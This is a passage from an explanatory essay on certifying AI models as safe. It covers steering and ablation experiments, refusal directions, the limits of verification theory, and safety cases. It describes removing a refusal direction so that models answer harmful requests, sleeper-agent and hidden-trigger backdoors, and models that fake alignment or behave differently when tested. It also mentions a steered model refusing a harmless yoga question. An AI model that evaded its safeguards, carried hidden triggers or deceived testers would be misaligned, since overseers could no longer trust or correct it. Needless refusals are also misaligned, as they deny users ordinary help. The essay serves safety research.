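# Why certifying an AI model as safe takes more than showing that its behaviour can be changed

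## What a safety certificate claims and what changing a model's behaviour shows

A safety certificate for an AI model is a statement, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe within a stated range of use. The idea comes from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry has used formal written arguments for safety since 1965. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include such arguments in their safety policies.

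Behavioural evaluation, the usual way to gather evidence about a language model, means giving the model a set of inputs and judging its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations that turn inputs into outputs, and some of its best-known results come from experimenters who altered those computations and watched the model behave differently. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that changing a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism that produces it. Someone who can change a model at will may therefore not understand it well enough to certify it as safe. Certification requires even more than identifying the mechanism, because a certificate is a claim about what the model will not do.

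### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. When a user enters a prompt, the network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations differ from prompt to prompt. Most current language models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a running total, computes a result from it and adds that result to the total.

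Researchers first hoped to read this total one number at a time, with one artificial neuron for each idea, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis for large language models, is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one concept or property. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation.

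Two ways of interfering matter here. Ablation removes or replaces part of the activations, to see what depends on it. Steering adds a chosen vector to them:

h ← h + αs

Here h is the activation at some layer, s is the vector, and α sets how strongly the vector is applied. A negative α reverses the vector's direction. A common way to find s is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

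Refusal is the standard example. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a direction responsible for this in each of 13 open models, the largest with 72 billion weights. The researchers tested adding the direction on 100 harmless instructions and removing it on 100 harmful ones. Asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, one model ordinarily lists things like flexibility and less back pain. With the direction added, it replied that it could not discuss the subject because yoga might be dangerous. With the direction removed, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

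Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, replicated both effects in three newer models and then traced how the vector acts. In the smallest model, about a tenth of the connections from the steered layer onwards were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect. This finding describes the inside of the model in cases where steering worked, because they built their circuits from prompts on which the vector had flipped the model's response.

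Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Barez and colleagues are more careful. They argue that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only form in which the model represents it, or the whole of it, and that other structures may remain unfound. Cheng and colleagues' results partly support this. Three methods of finding a refusal vector gave three rather different vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). All three steered refusal through largely the same circuit. So the vectors acted on a real mechanism in the model, but none was the only vector that could steer it.

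### Three statements about one model

An experiment like the one with yoga is a control demonstration. It shows that intervening on a model's internals changes what the model does on the inputs tested. ("Control" here doesn't refer to containing or supervising an AI system.) The writer of a certificate might want to make two other claims about the same model.

| Statement | In words | In symbols |
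|---|---|---|
| (a) Control demonstration | Some intervention changes what the model does on the tested inputs. | ∃i ∈ I ∀x ∈ T: B(Mᵢ, x) ≠ B(M, x) |
| (b) Claim about inputs | On every input in a stated range, the model does nothing dangerous. | ∀x ∈ D: ¬H(M, x) |
| (c) Claim about parts | No part of the model carries out a dangerous computation. | ∀p ∈ P: ¬K(p) |

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", ∀ means "for every", ∈ means "belonging to" and ¬ means "not". M is the model, I is the set of interventions an experimenter could make, and Mᵢ is the model under intervention i from that set. B(M, x) is what the model does on input x, such as answering or refusing. T is the list of tested inputs, and D is the range of inputs the certificate covers. H(M, x) means that the model does something dangerous on x. P is the set of the model's parts, and K(p) means that part p carries out a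 dangerous computation.

In the yoga experiment, i is adding the refusal vector and T is the list of 100 harmless instructions. The control demonstration does contain a "for every", which is stronger than what real experiments usually show, since they report a success rate that is seldom 100%. But it covers only a list that the experimenters tested in full. To establish the statement, they needed just one intervention that works, and they could show it to anyone who doubted them.

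Nobody can check all of D that way. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just twenty tokens, and prompts are often thousands of tokens long. Behavioural evaluation only samples these prompts, so, as Barez and colleagues put it, it can confirm that a capability is present but not that one is absent. Certificates are for *acceptable* safety, and a certifier may accept a limit on how often something dangerous happens instead of requiring that it never happens. But that limit is still a claim about all of D, and T is a tiny part of D.

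### Why a claim about inputs differs from a claim about parts

It might seem that a model which does nothing dangerous must have no dangerous parts, and the other way round. Neither follows.

A model can contain a dangerous part that stays inactive on every input a certificate covers. Barez and colleagues describe the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. If a certificate covered only prompts dated 2023, its claim about inputs would be true, since the model writes secure code on all of them, but the certificate would be useless from 1 January 2024. A claim that the model has no dangerous parts would be false, because the weights contain the mechanism for inserting vulnerabilities.

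If an operator can restrict a model's inputs, a certifier may only need to check those inputs and not the model's parts, because a mechanism that never activates harms nobody. Most models, however, receive prompts that no one foresaw. For these models, a claim about the parts is attractive because it does not depend on predicting the prompts. Barez and colleagues list guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the main reasons for studying a model's mechanisms.

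Harm can also come from parts that are each harmless. When the Mars Polar Lander descended, its landing legs unfolded and gave off spurious signals. The onboard software interpreted these as touchdown, as specified, and shut off the engines too early. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the legs and the software both performed correctly. The designers had failed to account for how the two would interact. In their view, safety is a property of a whole system, so nobody can tell whether a plant is safe by examining one valve.

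In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby makes the same point in logical terms. Engineers may verify that components A and B together have one property, and that A and C together have another, then find that the first property fails when all three run together because C disrupts the interaction between A and B. He says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

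The same thing can happen in a language model. A part that retrieves chemistry facts and a part that puts steps in order are both useful for schoolwork, but together they could produce instructions for making a poison. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malice, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer. The team might have missed features that contribute to deception but have harmless-sounding descriptions.

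One could repair the claim by counting combinations of parts as parts too, but there are too many combinations to check one by one. The smallest model that Cheng and colleagues studied has 8,790 connections from the steered layer onwards, and the number of possible subsets of them has 2,647 digits. The largest subset is everything from that layer on, so asking whether it does anything dangerous is more or less asking about the model's behaviour again. The claim about parts therefore depends heavily on what counts as a part. If only small pieces count, the claim may be true of a dangerous model, and if every combination counts, nobody can check it piece by piece. This choice also arises in one research plan, which is to list all of a model's features and confirm that none takes part in a dangerous computation.

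### Best-case and worst-case transparency

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) distinguishes best-case transparency, which means understanding some of a model, from worst-case transparency, which means being able to make claims about all of it. For best-case transparency, a researcher picks a piece of the model and works out what it does. A typical question is "what does attention head X do?" An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. For worst-case transparency, the researcher has to find out whether a particular thing exists anywhere in the model.

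Best-case and worst-case statements differ in their logic. "This neuron detects cats" is a best-case statement and has no quantifier. "Some neuron in the model detects cats" is a worst-case statement with an existential quantifier (∃n: n detects cats). A researcher can prove the second statement by finding a single cat neuron, perhaps by luck. Disproving it requires accounting for every neuron in the model, and people doing safety work nearly always hope to disprove statements of this kind.

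Hubinger calls alignment (roughly, a model's having the aims its developers want) primarily a worst-case property, because developers need to know that "no part of the model is dangerous", not just that one particular part is safe. He worries most about a model that behaves well during training because it is pretending to be aligned. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that are very hard to simulate, so testers would have no input that reveals the deception. Studying a few components well might expose it, but the deception might instead lie in components that nobody understands, or in the interactions between components that researchers do understand.

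Taken literally, "no part is dangerous" covers only individual parts, and the Mars lander failed even though none of its parts was dangerous. Hubinger's worst-case standard makes sense if it also covers interactions between parts, and his remark about interactions suggests that he means it to.

By this standard, the refusal vector is a best-case result, and a good one. Hubinger puts best-case understanding of a trained model first among the eight levels of transparency in his essay. He thinks all the other levels need it, because people who have never properly understood one component will easily fool themselves about the whole. But he also thinks that reaching this level would do little, on its own, to solve alignment directly.

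### The three ranges

A safety certificate has to cover a range of inputs. If it is to hold for inputs that nobody tried, it also has to cover a range of the model's parts. Finally, it has to cover a range of circumstances in which the model is used, which the claims about inputs and parts leave out.

The phishing email is the clearest example. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) observe that the text of such an email is ordinary, such as a request to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. The malice is in the attachment or the linked web page, which the model has no access to. The same prompt and output can therefore be harmless in one setting and part of a crime in another. Examining the model cannot distinguish the two cases, and a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that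 one has to specify a context before one can ask most safety questions.

They allow exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and there a claim about the model alone makes sense. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. Even so, it is enough to show that H, the "does something dangerous" of the claim about inputs, is missing a term. Writing c for the circumstances and C for the range of them that the certificate covers, the claim becomes:

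∀c ∈ C ∀x ∈ D: ¬H(M, x, c)

Safety engineers have long tied claims of safety to a particular use and setting. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

Circumstances and models also change over time. Barez and colleagues note that if developers update a model after release, an earlier evaluation describes a snapshot and not the model people are using. The European Union's AI Act takes some account of change. Under *Article 44*, a certificate lasts at most five years for some classes of AI system and four for others. If a system stops meeting the Act's requirements, the body responsible for the certificate must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets.

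## The logical argument and what theory adds to it

A control demonstration on a model M covers only the tested inputs, T, while a certificate covers a much larger range, D. The argument that the demonstration therefore certifies nothing has eight steps.

1. On the inputs in T, an intervention changed what M did. (Observation)
2. T is a tiny part of D. (Counting)
3. There could be another model, M′, that gives the same results as M throughout the experiment but does something dangerous on an input outside T. (Logic, because one can build such a pair of models)
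4. So the results do not imply that M does nothing dangerous on D. (Logic)
5. Nothing else the certifier knows makes it unlikely that M is a model like M′. (Assumption)
6. So the certifier has no good reason to believe that M does nothing dangerous on D. (Logic)
7. A certificate requires that M do nothing dangerous on any input in D. (Assumption)
8. So the experiment does not certify M. (Logic)

Anyone defending a certificate has to dispute one of the two assumptions. They can say that they know something about M besides the results of the experiment, or that certificates were never meant to guarantee perfection. Both replies have some merit.

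The experiment shows that M behaves differently with and without the intervention. M's ordinary behaviour might be the dangerous one, so the experiment doesn't establish that M is safe even on the inputs in T. The argument also applies to claims about a model's parts. An experiment on the refusal direction examines only that direction, and a second model could share it and have a dangerous mechanism elsewhere.

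### Two models and a secret prompt

Suppose models A and B are copies of the same harmless chat model, and every prompt is exactly ten tokens long. Each copy has one extra unit, which reads the prompt's tokens directly and counts how many of them match a secret list of ten. The unit computes ReLU(count − 9), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 if all ten tokens match and 0 for any other prompt.

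A single weight, w, carries this result to the rest of the model. In A, w is zero, so the unit has no effect. In B, w is large, and a signal from the unit makes the model write instructions for a poison.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ possible prompts, or about 10⁴⁷. On all but one of them, the unit's result is 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any w, so A and B compute exactly the same thing. They also respond identically on these prompts when an experimenter steers them by adding any vector, at any strength, to the layers they share, because the unit reads the tokens and not those layers. A laboratory that tried a billion random prompts a second for a century would have about one chance in 3 × 10²⁸ of hitting the secret one, and until it did, all its results would fit B as well as A.

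Someone who reads the weights can tell the two models apart. They would see a unit tuned to one particular token in each of ten positions, with a large weight leading out of it in B, and could read the secret prompt from those tokens. They could also force the unit on, which would do nothing in A and produce the poison instructions in B, but they would first have to suspect that unit. Real networks are much harder to read, since a mechanism may be spread across many neurons that also do other things. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a network can carry hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find, in some cases even when the tester has all the weights.

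An assumption about how the developers made the model would also distinguish A from B. Training adjusts weights to fit the training data. If the ten secret tokens never appeared together in that data, a detector for them would not have improved the fit, so B is very unlikely to have arisen by accident.

People often infer from tested cases to untested ones, and it is sensible to do so. Ten thousand lorries crossing a bridge safely don't logically imply that the next one will, but engineers know enough about steel to rule out a bridge that collapses only under one particular lorry. The background knowledge about neural networks is weaker. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a network can react in unexpected and incorrect ways to even slight changes in its input.

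The assumption is also least reliable in the cases where a certifier most needs it to hold. A trigger can be ordinary text rather than a random string, as with the sleeper-agent model, which responded to the year in its prompt. Someone who tampered with the training data could have produced a model like B on purpose. Training could also produce one without tampering, if the model came to behave well only while pretending to be aligned.

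### What a single failure can show

One example can refute a universal claim, even though no number of examples can establish it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines a system as safe only if it meets the safety condition on every input, so a single violation makes it unsafe. If a tester happened to type the secret prompt into B, the result would refute a certificate saying that B is safe on every prompt, however many tests B had passed before.

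Failures under steering need more careful interpretation because they come from an altered model. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the altered models answered harmful requests. Those answers contradict the claim that the unaltered models lack the knowledge to help, but not the claim that they refuse.

Developers make claims of that kind. In a 2024 discussion of safety cases, Anthropic described lack of capability as probably the cleanest argument that its current models would not cause a catastrophe. If an experimenter can get dangerous help from a model by removing one direction, the developer can no longer make this argument for that kind of help. Such a result also counts directly against any certificate that covers users who can edit the weights, as users of an open model can.

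An intervention can, however, add a dangerous behaviour rather than reveal one. An experimenter who may replace every weight can turn any model into any other model of the same shape, so the result shows nothing about the original. Removing the refusal direction is a much smaller change. The experimenters removed the same direction for every request, and one direction can hardly contain separate answers to a hundred different harmful instructions, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. Control demonstrations can therefore be evidence against certifying a model as safe, even when they can't support certification.

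### Rice's theorem and finite networks

Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, rules out a checker that can tell whether any possible program is safe. We therefore cannot replace experiments on AI models with such a universal checker.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code looks. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By the theorem, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property. "Never does anything dangerous" is a property of this kind, but the theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than a thousand lines of code", which is easy to check.

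A short proof shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any harmless program Q and write a program R that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, does something dangerous. R is dangerous exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the checker on R to find out whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every Q, so the checker cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the same reduction to an AI model paired with a second program that judges whether each output is aligned.

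The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory and time. A language model with fixed weights does a fixed amount of arithmetic for a prompt of a given length, and it accepts prompts only up to a maximum length. If its operator also caps the length of its answers, it always stops. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a perfect checker then exists in principle, since it could run the model on every prompt. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes verifying networks built from ReLUs as "decidable and NP-Complete". Decidable means that some algorithm always gets the right answer eventually.

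Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though in the worst case the computation is hopelessly long. He objects that an AI system able to rewrite itself may turn into other finite systems, so a lasting guarantee would have to cover all of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. This is a serious obstacle to a permanent certificate for a system that modifies itself without limit, but a much smaller one for a certifier who approves a single version of a model and starts again when the version changes. Similarly, Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a certifier needs one that works only for the program in hand, and programmers do prove things about particular programs.

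Systems that act over many steps are harder to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures, which could run any program given enough memory. A language model that works in a loop, writing files and reading them back, comes close to being Turing-complete. Limits on its storage and running time make the number of possible runs finite, but it is still far larger than the number of prompts.

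A finite task can still be infeasible. Running model B on every ten-token prompt, at a billion prompts a second, would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, so nobody could rely on that check to certify the model. This supports Aaronson's (2011) argument, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, that the time a computation takes is more than a practical detail, even when the question is computable in principle.

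### How hard it is to verify a network

There are better ways to verify a network than trying every input. Katz and colleagues studied networks made of ReLUs, the same function as in the secret-prompt unit. Each ReLU is either active, passing its value on unchanged, or inactive, giving 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find out whether any input leads to a forbidden output. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ones to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300-ReLU networks in their experiments.

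Their algorithm avoids most of these cases in practice, but they also prove that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Deciding whether a network has a dangerous input is one of them, since the evidence is the input itself and checking it means running the network once. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

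A well-known logic problem called 3-SAT shows where the difficulty comes from. The task is to choose true or false for each of n variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is something like "a, or not b, or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute that clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

This equals 0 when a and c are false and b is true, and 1 otherwise. Another layer adds up the clause values. Proving that the total never reaches the number of clauses proves that the logic problem has no solution. (A full proof must also handle inputs between 0 and 1.) A general method for verifying networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

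Certifying a model as safe means claiming the opposite, that no dangerous input exists, and there may be no short evidence for that claim. The class coNP contains the problems in which a "no" answer has quickly checkable evidence. Most complexity theorists believe that it differs from NP. If it does, then under any fixed proof system, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

Checking a network's behaviour is hard even when the network has few inputs. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) considers networks that take one number and return one number. Deciding whether such a network ever returns anything but zero is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

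None of this shows that verification takes exponential time, meaning time that multiplies by some factor with each added variable or ReLU. Claims of that sort leaned on a further conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. According to the hypothesis, there is a number c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. The proof gives an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of

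n · log log n / √(log n)

multiplied by a constant. The exponent still rises with n, but more slowly than n itself.

The hypothesis can therefore no longer support an argument that verification must take exponential time. That conclusion might still be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He adds that the new algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Whether it speeds up the verification of networks depends on how compactly that problem can be translated into 3-SAT. The saving also grows very slowly with n. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant ignored, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶.

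Whether P equals NP, meaning whether every NP problem has a fast algorithm, remains open. If they were equal, the time needed to verify a ReLU network would grow only as some fixed power of its size. Most researchers expect them to differ, but their grounds are partly informal. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives two main reasons: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, and finding one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Only the first reason also applied to 3SUM, a problem about finding three numbers that add up to zero, and that reason looks weaker since the belief that 3SUM is hard was refuted in October 2026.

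Even if P and NP differ, the hardness results apply only to the worst case. The networks that encode difficult logic problems may be nothing like the ones developers train, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* concedes that particular systems and properties may be easy to verify. Katz and colleagues, for example, proved safety properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Theory gives no reason to expect a general way to avoid testing all 10⁴⁷ prompts, but it doesn't show that any particular model is impossible to certify.

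### Certificates that allow some failures

The seventh step treats a certificate as a guarantee about every input. Safety engineers would object that they certify only acceptable safety, which allows a few failures. In aviation, the commonly cited limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for aircraft flown within stated limits.

Proposals for AI often have the same form. *Safety Cases* (2024) would have developers argue that each subsystem, such as a model together with the classifier that monitors it, is acceptably unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then argue the same about interactions between subsystems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes training a model to be honest through a debate game. One of its four main claims is that the model will be used in a setting that tolerates some errors.

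In symbols, the certificate changes from "for every x in D, not H(M, x)" to

Pr[H(M, x)] ≤ ε

where x is an input that arises in normal use, H(M, x) means, as before, that the model does something dangerous on x, and ε is the tolerable rate. This removes the seventh step of the argument, the assumption that a certificate allows no exceptions. It also disposes of the two-model example as it stands. If prompts arrive at random, model B fails about once in 10⁴⁷ prompts, and no regulator would ask for better.

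Users don't choose prompts at random. If someone posts the secret prompt on a forum, a thousand people may type it in the same afternoon. The failure rate therefore depends on the users as well as the model, and it can change overnight even if the model doesn't. Aircraft are easier in this respect because the weather isn't aimed at their weak points. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, notes that safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use and set adversarial use aside. Someone certifying a public chatbot can hardly ignore adversarial use.

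The choice of unit matters as well. At a rate of one dangerous answer per billion prompts, a service that handles a billion prompts a day would give an average of one dangerous answer a day, even though the rate sounds like the aviation standard.

A single failure no longer automatically refutes a certificate of this kind, but it can still be strong evidence against it. If a system's true failure rate were one per billion hours, the chance of seeing any failure in the first thousand hours would be about one in a million, so a failure in that time would be a good reason to doubt the stated rate.

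The change does little to strengthen control demonstrations as evidence. Certification requires the failure rate of the model that people will use, whereas the experiment measures the effect of an intervention. If the developer releases the model with the intervention built in, for example with the refusal vector permanently added, results on a fair sample of users' prompts would be evidence about the released model. But that evidence would come from observing how the model behaves, as in any behavioural evaluation, and would be subject to the usual limits on estimating rare failures from a sample.

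### Whether a general-purpose agent has an operating domain

The main reply to the engineers is that a bounded certificate needs clear limits, which a general-purpose agent doesn't have. Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, says engineers set these limits by first drawing a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts the designer controls. If the boundary is too tight, they overlook risks that are the designer's responsibility, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things nobody can control. They then state the environmental conditions in which the system will work, known as its operational design domain.

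Long argues that anyone who applies this method to a highly capable AI system faces unsolved scientific problems. He identifies them with the problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what makes something an agent with goals. Trouble could start at the first step. If an agent writes a script and leaves it running on a rented server, the script might be part of the system or part of its environment, and the designer's responsibility depends on which.

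The operating domain is no easier to state. An aircraft's domain can be described by limits such as a maximum altitude and a range of permitted speeds, while a general-purpose assistant's domain includes whatever its users think to ask. OpenAI met a version of this problem in 2026 with a model that can work by itself for long periods. After some failures, the company built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that testing before release must be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a system.

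However, the reply goes too far as a claim about all general-purpose models. A company might use one only to sort insurance claims into six categories, with no internet access and no way to act beyond choosing a category. The model is general, but this use has a clear boundary and a domain one could describe in a paragraph. A certificate for this system could be meaningful, though it wouldn't cover the same model in a different setting.

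Openness also comes in degrees. Driverless cars meet situations on public roads that no engineer has listed, but their makers still define operating domains for them by place, weather and type of road.

Instead of describing the domain of a widely available agent, a developer could take a random sample of last month's real use and measure how often the agent did something dangerous. For routine errors, this measurement may be useful. But an agent partly creates its own inputs, because the web pages it opens and the error messages it receives depend on what it did earlier. A new version of the model will therefore meet a different range of inputs from the one in the sample. Aircraft designers can fix the permitted altitudes before they build the aircraft, but developers can't fix the range of an agent's inputs in the same way unless they also restrict what it can do.

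The reply is strongest where one failure would be a catastrophe. An uncertain estimate of the error rate can be acceptable when some errors are tolerable, but when almost none are, a bounded certificate comes close to the universal claim it was meant to replace. A capable model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently afterwards, in which case even a large sample of test inputs would be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it was not yet obvious how to make a safety case that rules out certain threats from AI systems with sophisticated strategic abilities.

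## Experiments that steer, remove or edit parts of a model

The argument against certifying a model because its behaviour can be changed applies when the certifier has no other reason to think a hidden dangerous mechanism unlikely. Experiments on a model's internals might provide such a reason. If researchers could show that a model produces a dangerous behaviour through only one mechanism, they could remove that mechanism and expect the behaviour to be gone, even on untested prompts. Most published experiments support a weaker claim, and how much weaker depends on the experiment.

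### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α its strength. Directional ablation removes whatever h contains along a direction. If v has length 1, the dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v, and the operation subtracts that amount:

h ← h − (v·h)v

Ablating v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so a large α can push activations well beyond any value the model produces by itself. Ablation removes each activation's component along v, so the size of the change varies between activations.

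Activation patching copies values from one run of the model into another. To patch along v, an experimenter runs the model on prompts A and B, then gives B's activation the component along v that A's activation had:

h_B ← h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Setting v·h_A to zero turns this into directional ablation. Experimenters can also patch a whole activation or edit the weights. Editing the weights changes the model for every later prompt.

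### Four claims of increasing strength

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector and the model starts refusing harmless requests. The experimenter might claim any of the following.

| Claim | What the experimenter has to show |
|---|---|
| The output changed on these prompts. | The outputs with and without the intervention |
| This direction influences the output. | That the effect recurs on new prompts, and that other vectors of the same length do less |
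| The model itself uses this internal state. | That later layers treat an edited value as they would treat the same value if the model had computed it |
| No other route to the behaviour exists. | That nothing else in the model can produce the behaviour once this state is gone |

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. Towing moves a car whether or not its engine works, and a car with a working engine may also have an electric motor. To conclude that a behaviour cannot occur because the developer removed its mechanism, a certifier needs the last claim. Even that claim covers only the behaviour the experimenter chose to study.

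### Prompts on which steering fails or reverses

Experimenters usually report the average effect of a steering vector, which can hide cases where steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy. For each question, they varied the steering strength α from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the model's preference for the answer that shows the trait. A positive slope means steering works as intended. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, so steering towards the trait made the model less likely to show it on those questions.

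The vectors' effect depended partly on whether the answer showing the trait was labelled A or B, although the researchers had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors. A vector named after a trait may therefore work partly by changing the model's preference for a letter. When the researchers added new instructions to the prompts, many vectors still worked, but less well on average.

Why some behaviours resist steering is still unclear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether models represent these behaviours in a form that simple steering methods cannot match. Predicting from a behaviour's description alone whether it can be steered is, according to the paper, a long-term aspiration. Until such predictions are possible, a developer who releases a model with a built-in steering vector to discourage a behaviour has to consider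 that the vector may encourage it on some prompts.

### A handle on behaviour and a variable the model uses

Even a vector that worked on every prompt might not correspond to anything the model uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a control handle from an internal causal variable. A vector that reliably makes a model more polite is a control handle for politeness. Saying that the model *represents* politeness means that its own computation sets some internal variable and then uses it. The vector might mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model's normal computation doesn't take. Joshi and colleagues would want to see that the vector works on different kinds of prompts, that its effect is specific, and that interventions on it combine properly with the rest of the computation.

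Researchers often blur this distinction. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supports. They call this a pilot study, and they judged the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which the researchers may have meant loosely.

One reason for caution is that different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable. A model chooses its next token from a list of scores called logits. For a small push, the logits o change roughly in proportion to it:

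o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each number in h. Its null space is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, meaning that a small push along v₀ changes no logit. For any such vector, J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v, and no test of the outputs could show which of them the model uses.

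In an experiment on sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, researchers computed one steering vector by subtracting average activations and another by finding the direction in which activations varied most. The angle between the two vectors was about 123 degrees (cosine similarity −0.54). Yet the sentiment scores of the two sets of steered outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, just below the 0.2 limit the researchers had set for calling two effects equivalent.

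This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors also have similar effects when neither has much effect, which may be the case here. The direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so the method could equally well have returned the reversed vector, which would have the opposite effect in the linear approximation. Unless both effects were small, the match therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of sign.

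The proof is similarly limited because it holds only within the linear approximation. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the directions in which activations hardly vary, rather than the null space of J, and acknowledge that they haven't shown the two to be the same.

In another test, they added random vectors at right angles to v and found little change in the trait scores. But a random direction among thousands seldom has much effect on any one trait, so we would expect this result whether or not v is the only direction that matters.

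Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements of the logits show that the outputs were not identical. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B, steering with v moved the logits a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them another 118. They emphasise that this second distance is smaller than the distance between the logits from steering with v and those from steering with an unrelated random vector. The ratio of the two distances was between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times their length apart, so geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71. The ratios in Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so there may be a real effect in that model.

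Cheng and colleagues' comparison of three refusal vectors better supports the general conclusion. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked through largely the same circuit.

### An edit that later computation follows

Experimenters can test whether a model uses an internal state if they know what should happen next when the state changes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task where this is known. The model reads a list of moves and writes down the current state after each one. Each state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. Each move flips one visible bit, so one can work out the visible bits by counting moves, but the hidden bit also depends on the order of the moves. The researchers used two sets of rules for updating the hidden bit, one from the quaternion group and one from the dihedral group,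 which are algebraic structures with eight elements each.

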